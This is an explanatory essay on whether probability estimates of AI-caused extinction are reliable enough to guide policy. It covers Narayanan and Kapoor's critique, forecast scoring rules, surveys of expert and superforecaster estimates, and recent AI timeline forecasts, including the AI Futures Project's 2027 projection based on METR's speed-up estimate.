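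## Are probabilities of catastrophe from AI too poorly founded to guide policy?

The filter company could test its forecast by selling the filter in one town. Human extinction can't be tested on a small scale, so an estimate of the chance that AI will cause it rests almost entirely on guessed inputs. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on such estimates. They accept the forecasts as research or as an aid to private decisions, but object to using them to justify policies that restrict what people may do, such as limits on releasing AI models openly. A government that imposes such limits has to explain why the risk justifies them, and it can't do that by citing a number alone.

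### Where a probability can come from

Most estimates of risk come from counting. A car insurer counts past accidents among similar drivers, a group forecasters call a *reference class*. The choice of group might change the answer by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps to predict the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

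A reliable theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has watched an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extend the pattern to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated the computing power AGI would need by assuming that it matches the human brain's, but even a correct figure wouldn't show whether people could control AGI.

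The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. Some forecasters allow for the chance that their whole line of reasoning is wrong, as Ord and colleagues recommend. But no model can calculate the chance that it is wrong, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the final figure is always a guess.

### Can a track record show whom to believe?

A forecast can deserve trust if the person making it has forecast well before. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for geopolitics, but they say that a good record on elections is little evidence of skill at predicting extinction. They add that accuracy scores barely change when a forecaster habitually overestimates rare events.

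Their thought experiment has two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The *logarithmic score* gives a penalty of −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If she calls an event 1% likely, it costs her 4.6 if it happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. With a floor of ε, the calculation runs like this:

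1. The forecasters differ only on events with a true chance below ε, which are a share ε of all events.
2. On those events, the accurate forecaster's average advantage is about ε/4. Over all events it is ε²/4, or 0.000025 for a floor of 1%.
3. Individual scores vary far more than that by luck, with a variance of roughly 0.1, so the average of N scores has a variance of 0.1/N.
4. The luck becomes smaller than the advantage only when N is around 1/ε⁴, which is a hundred million forecasts.

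With the Brier score, the advantage is even smaller and the answer is about a trillion. These are order-of-magnitude estimates that leave out constant factors, and including them would raise the hundred million to about two billion.

However, the two forecasters answer different questions, so most of the luck comes from one of them getting harder questions. If they answer the same ones, somewhat over 100,000 questions are enough. Only one in a hundred of those is about an event with a true chance below 1%, so a tournament of such events would need somewhat more than 1,000 questions. Bigger exaggerations take fewer questions to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, and if 1% were right, the chance of that would be only 5%.

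A forecaster's record can show that they exaggerate the probability of rare events, if there are hundreds of comparable events to score. There are none for human extinction, and skill at predicting rare floods might not carry over to it. The argument therefore depends more on the missing reference class than on the scoring rules.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring pushes estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens gets an infinite penalty, so if she is unsure she has a reason to lean towards the top of her range. But she gets the best expected score by reporting the mean of her range, which, as Howard showed, is also the right probability for a single event. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the point about the mean, but suggest that the median may be closer to what people intuitively call a belief.

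### The answer depends on who is asked

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Over four months, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025), and the organisers encouraged them to try to change each other's minds (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The middle half of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by AI before 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Few people changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

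Later surveys have produced higher figures, though they asked broader questions and different people.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by AI before 2100 | 0.38% | |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by AI before 2100 | 3% | |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or permanent and severe loss of human power, from AI | 5% | 16.2% |
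| 59 attendees of a meeting on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent loss of human power before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience of a public event at Harvard | Extinction or severe loss of human power from AI | about 50% | 50.5% |

The last row comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which attributes much of the gap to people choosing to attend. Its question also added the word "unimpeded", and AI had advanced a lot since the 2023 survey. Narayanan and Kapoor think selection affects the experts too, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They also criticise the 2023 survey because many invited researchers didn't answer. The survey's leader replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate its methods.

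Individuals' estimates differ even more than those of groups. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists public estimates from below 0.01%, by Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by Roman Yampolskiy, both computer scientists. In September 2026, the Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

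The wording of a question can affect estimates as much as the choice of respondents. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes a survey of 912 college graduates. Asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers first mentioned some unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked people to fill in the X in "1-in-X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. For extinction by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. Since the researchers changed both the format and the examples, the results don't show which mattered more, but at least one set of answers must be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

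Ignorance can also push estimates up. In another of titotal's examples, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes is asked how likely a giant eruption at Yellowstone is in the next 50 years. He thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't happen, so he says 5%. Scientists put it at about 1 in 14,000, so his estimate is about 700 times too high.

Even plentiful data can be of little use if they come from much smaller events. Researchers fitted a curve to the deaths in more than 13,000 terrorist attacks. Extending it to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism over 50 years, an estimate titotal advises against taking seriously. The curve's exponent varied from 1.5 to 3 over the period the data cover. Because the extension goes seven orders of magnitude beyond the data, that variation alone can change the estimate by a factor of about 30 billion.

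### What the defenders of numbers reply

People who avoid probabilities still make claims about the future. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. He had earlier given an estimate of 46%, and a reader can't tell whether "meaningful" is higher or lower than that.

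A product manager at Metaculus made this case in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. In one example, two people put the risk from AI at one in a million and at 10%, and then an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises her estimate of the risk to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, moves only from 10% to 10.2%. The size of each change reflects how much the attack surprised them.

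The first person's figures are inconsistent, though. If she gives the attack a 1% chance and would put the risk at one in a thousand after it, her estimate beforehand has to be at least 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times what she said. This was presumably a slip, but it illustrates the defenders' point better than the original example does, because nobody could have found the inconsistency if she had called the risk "negligible".

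Defenders also point to one-off events that forecasters predicted well. In December 2021, Metaculus opened a question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine. Its community forecast was 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some newspapers were still publishing articles that said Russia wouldn't invade. The invasion began on 24 February. This is good evidence that forecasting isn't hopeless without a reference class, but it doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that forecasters can be good at geopolitics, where questions resolve within months and forecasters learn from their mistakes.

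Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay raised a harder objection by asking how they can be confident about that if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that a real optimist's estimate would be about a thousandth of 15%, but that number has no reference class either.

They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That is a reason to ask for more evidence from those who want restrictions, but it isn't evidence that restrictions would do harm, which they promised to argue in a later essay. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The reader agreed, but wanted policies that also help if the risk is high.

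### Is 1% a safe minimum?

Some people argue that the exact probability hardly matters, because even a 1% chance of losing everything would justify a great effort. The philosopher David Thorstad criticises this reasoning in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism. His main target is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk of extinction is high now but will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries and stay low for perhaps a million years. If that is true, surviving this century is enormously valuable. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is implausible and poorly supported, and he objects when its defenders reply only that it deserves a probability of at least 1%.

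One of his arguments is that anyone can invent a high-stakes scenario. He imagines a future dictator named Carol who tortures every living being, and he doesn't think this scenario deserves a 1% probability either. At most 100 mutually exclusive scenarios can have a 1% probability each, and people can describe far more than 100, so most must get much less. The probability also falls quickly when a scenario depends on several claims. If it needs six, and each has a 1% chance given the ones before it, the scenario has a one in a trillion chance.

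Richard Yetter Chappell, the philosopher whose argument Thorstad quotes, replied that people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with. He finds some of Thorstad's own assumptions extreme, such as near-certainty that people won't settle other star systems within 2,000 years. He says neither side can demand that the other accept its starting point by default.

Both have a point, but about different claims. Thorstad's objection is strong against a long chain of specific claims about the next million years. It is weaker against the simpler claim that people might lose control of AI, which depends on fewer steps. Researchers can also gather some evidence about that claim, for example by testing how AI systems behave. Not knowing the probability doesn't justify an estimate of 1% in either case.

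### Who has predicted AI progress well?

Narayanan and Kapoor do see a role for forecasts of AI milestones, because the outcomes arrive soon enough for forecasters to build a record. In 2024, they advised anyone who gave weight to the tournament's figures to prefer the superforecasters' over the AI experts'. Since then, the superforecasters have had the worse record on AI progress. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%, the Forecasting Research Institute reported after AI had reached that level.

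Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

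This record is evidence about how soon powerful AI will arrive. It is much weaker evidence about the chance of catastrophe after that, because someone who predicts benchmarks correctly can still be wrong about whether people will keep control of AI.

### Two forecasts, decades apart

One forecast in the table is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The other comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), a survey conducted in April and May.

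| | Lifland and colleagues | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | A company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI | A commercially available AI beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost |
| Forecast | Likely in 2027 | 80% chance before 2100; if so, the median is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters |
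| Condition | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Most of the panel agrees that it has happened |
| Main input | An estimate of how much AI already speeds up AI research at one company | The members' own judgement |

The definitions account for part of the gap, since a company could automate its own research years before AI can do every office job cheaply enough to sell. But Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That standard demands better performance than the panel's, though it includes no price limit or vote. The panel's median expert gives a 25% chance of its milestone by 2039, if it happens this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it happens this century gives roughly 20% by 2039, so the two groups disagree about more than definitions.

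### The number behind the 2027 forecast

Lifland and colleagues say that their biggest single source was a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks studying the AI company Anthropic, using internal data and interviews. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes the result in *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026). Since October 2025, the combined test score of Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how hard the tests are gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026, but said this was very uncertain. The public version of the report omits the evidence that growth in computing power can't explain the acceleration.

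Lifland and colleagues derive an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 from these figures. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives the same result:

speed-up due to AI = 1 + share due to AI × (total speed-up − 1)

| Total speed-up | If AI caused 50% of the increase | If AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.40 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 2.8 | 1.90 | 2.44 |

Only the total comes from test scores. More testing would narrow the rows, but it wouldn't show which column is right.

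METR's speed-up estimate of 1.7 contradicted the group's own model. Less than three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive version had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. The researchers then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which moved the median date for the automated researcher to February 2027. One rough estimate thus overrode nearly everything the model had implied before. The researchers kept the wrong futures if that estimate is too high, but if it is right, their old model was badly wrong, and they say they couldn't reach firm conclusions about why.

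They also tried simpler methods, mostly extending recent trends, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The dates agree fairly well, but the methods are not independent. One relies on Anthropic's own account of how much of its research AI does, and another on staff reports, which may be too high, of how much AI speeds up their work. All of them assume that recent trends will continue.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the forecast dates moved in the right direction but too far. He puts the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He says small changes in how fast progress accelerates can shift the date a lot, and that much of the evidence was already public before METR's report.

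### Earlier versions and their critics

The same group's forecasts had moved in both directions over the previous year, usually because the researchers changed a premise or found new evidence for one.

| Update | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Smaller speed-ups from AI before it can fully automate coding | Full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than in the *AI 2027* model |
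| April 2026 | New evidence since December | One author's median for the same milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | A measure of how much AI speeds up software engineers replaced the length of tasks that AI can do | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | METR's estimate | An automated AI researcher likely in 2027 |

The first two rows come from *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Critics had attacked the premises before these changes. The most thorough critique was titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which the researchers answered online. One reader of a draft described the model as a formal version of its builders' beliefs, so someone who didn't share those beliefs would have no reason to accept the result.

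Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted "huge weaknesses" in using task length. They don't know how long a task AI must be able to do before it can replace all software engineers, or whether the growth in task length is itself speeding up. Suppose the length doubles every four months. Ten more doublings take 40 months at a constant rate, but only 26 if each takes 10% less time than the one before. Twenty take 80 months at a constant rate, but only 35 if they speed up. If they keep speeding up this way, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months, so the length AI has to reach hardly affects the date. The two curves are hard to tell apart with only a few years of data.

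The replacement measure also has an input that nobody has observed. It extends the trend in how much faster engineers work with AI until the speedup reaches the level that full automation would imply, and the researchers have to choose that level.

Lifland and Kokotajlo checked their scenario's predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted speed, a figure they later revised to 75%. By November, METR's estimate of the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

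### The panel's inputs

The panel's forecasts come from the beliefs of several hundred people rather than from a formula that could be criticised. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A single median date leaves out both the disagreement and the uncertainty.

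The panel's short-term forecasts have also underestimated the pace of progress. In the spring survey, the median expert and superforecaster expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would manage software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% success. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This is evidence against the panel's later dates, but, as with the 2026 election polls, a past error doesn't show how much to correct the forecasts.

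Critics found a different problem in one of the panel's earlier questions, which asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. Someone who is sure that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, so her answer of 25% would predict the panel's vote rather than give her probability of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after the criticism, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

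### From a forecast to a policy

Lifland and colleagues say that if an automated researcher is coming in 2027, it is urgent to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI. Mowshowitz wants plans that work whether the crucial events happen in 2027 or later. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want policies that suit a range of estimates, although they start from the opposite view of the risk.

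A pause is harder to judge because its value depends on how much it would lower the risk, which can't be worked out from a date for powerful AI or a probability of catastrophe. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that this kind of judgment is easier for asteroids, because scientists can estimate the risk if nobody does anything. AI companies already work on making their systems do what people want because customers demand it, so it is unclear what "doing nothing" would mean. Someone who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe may already be assuming that governments will act.
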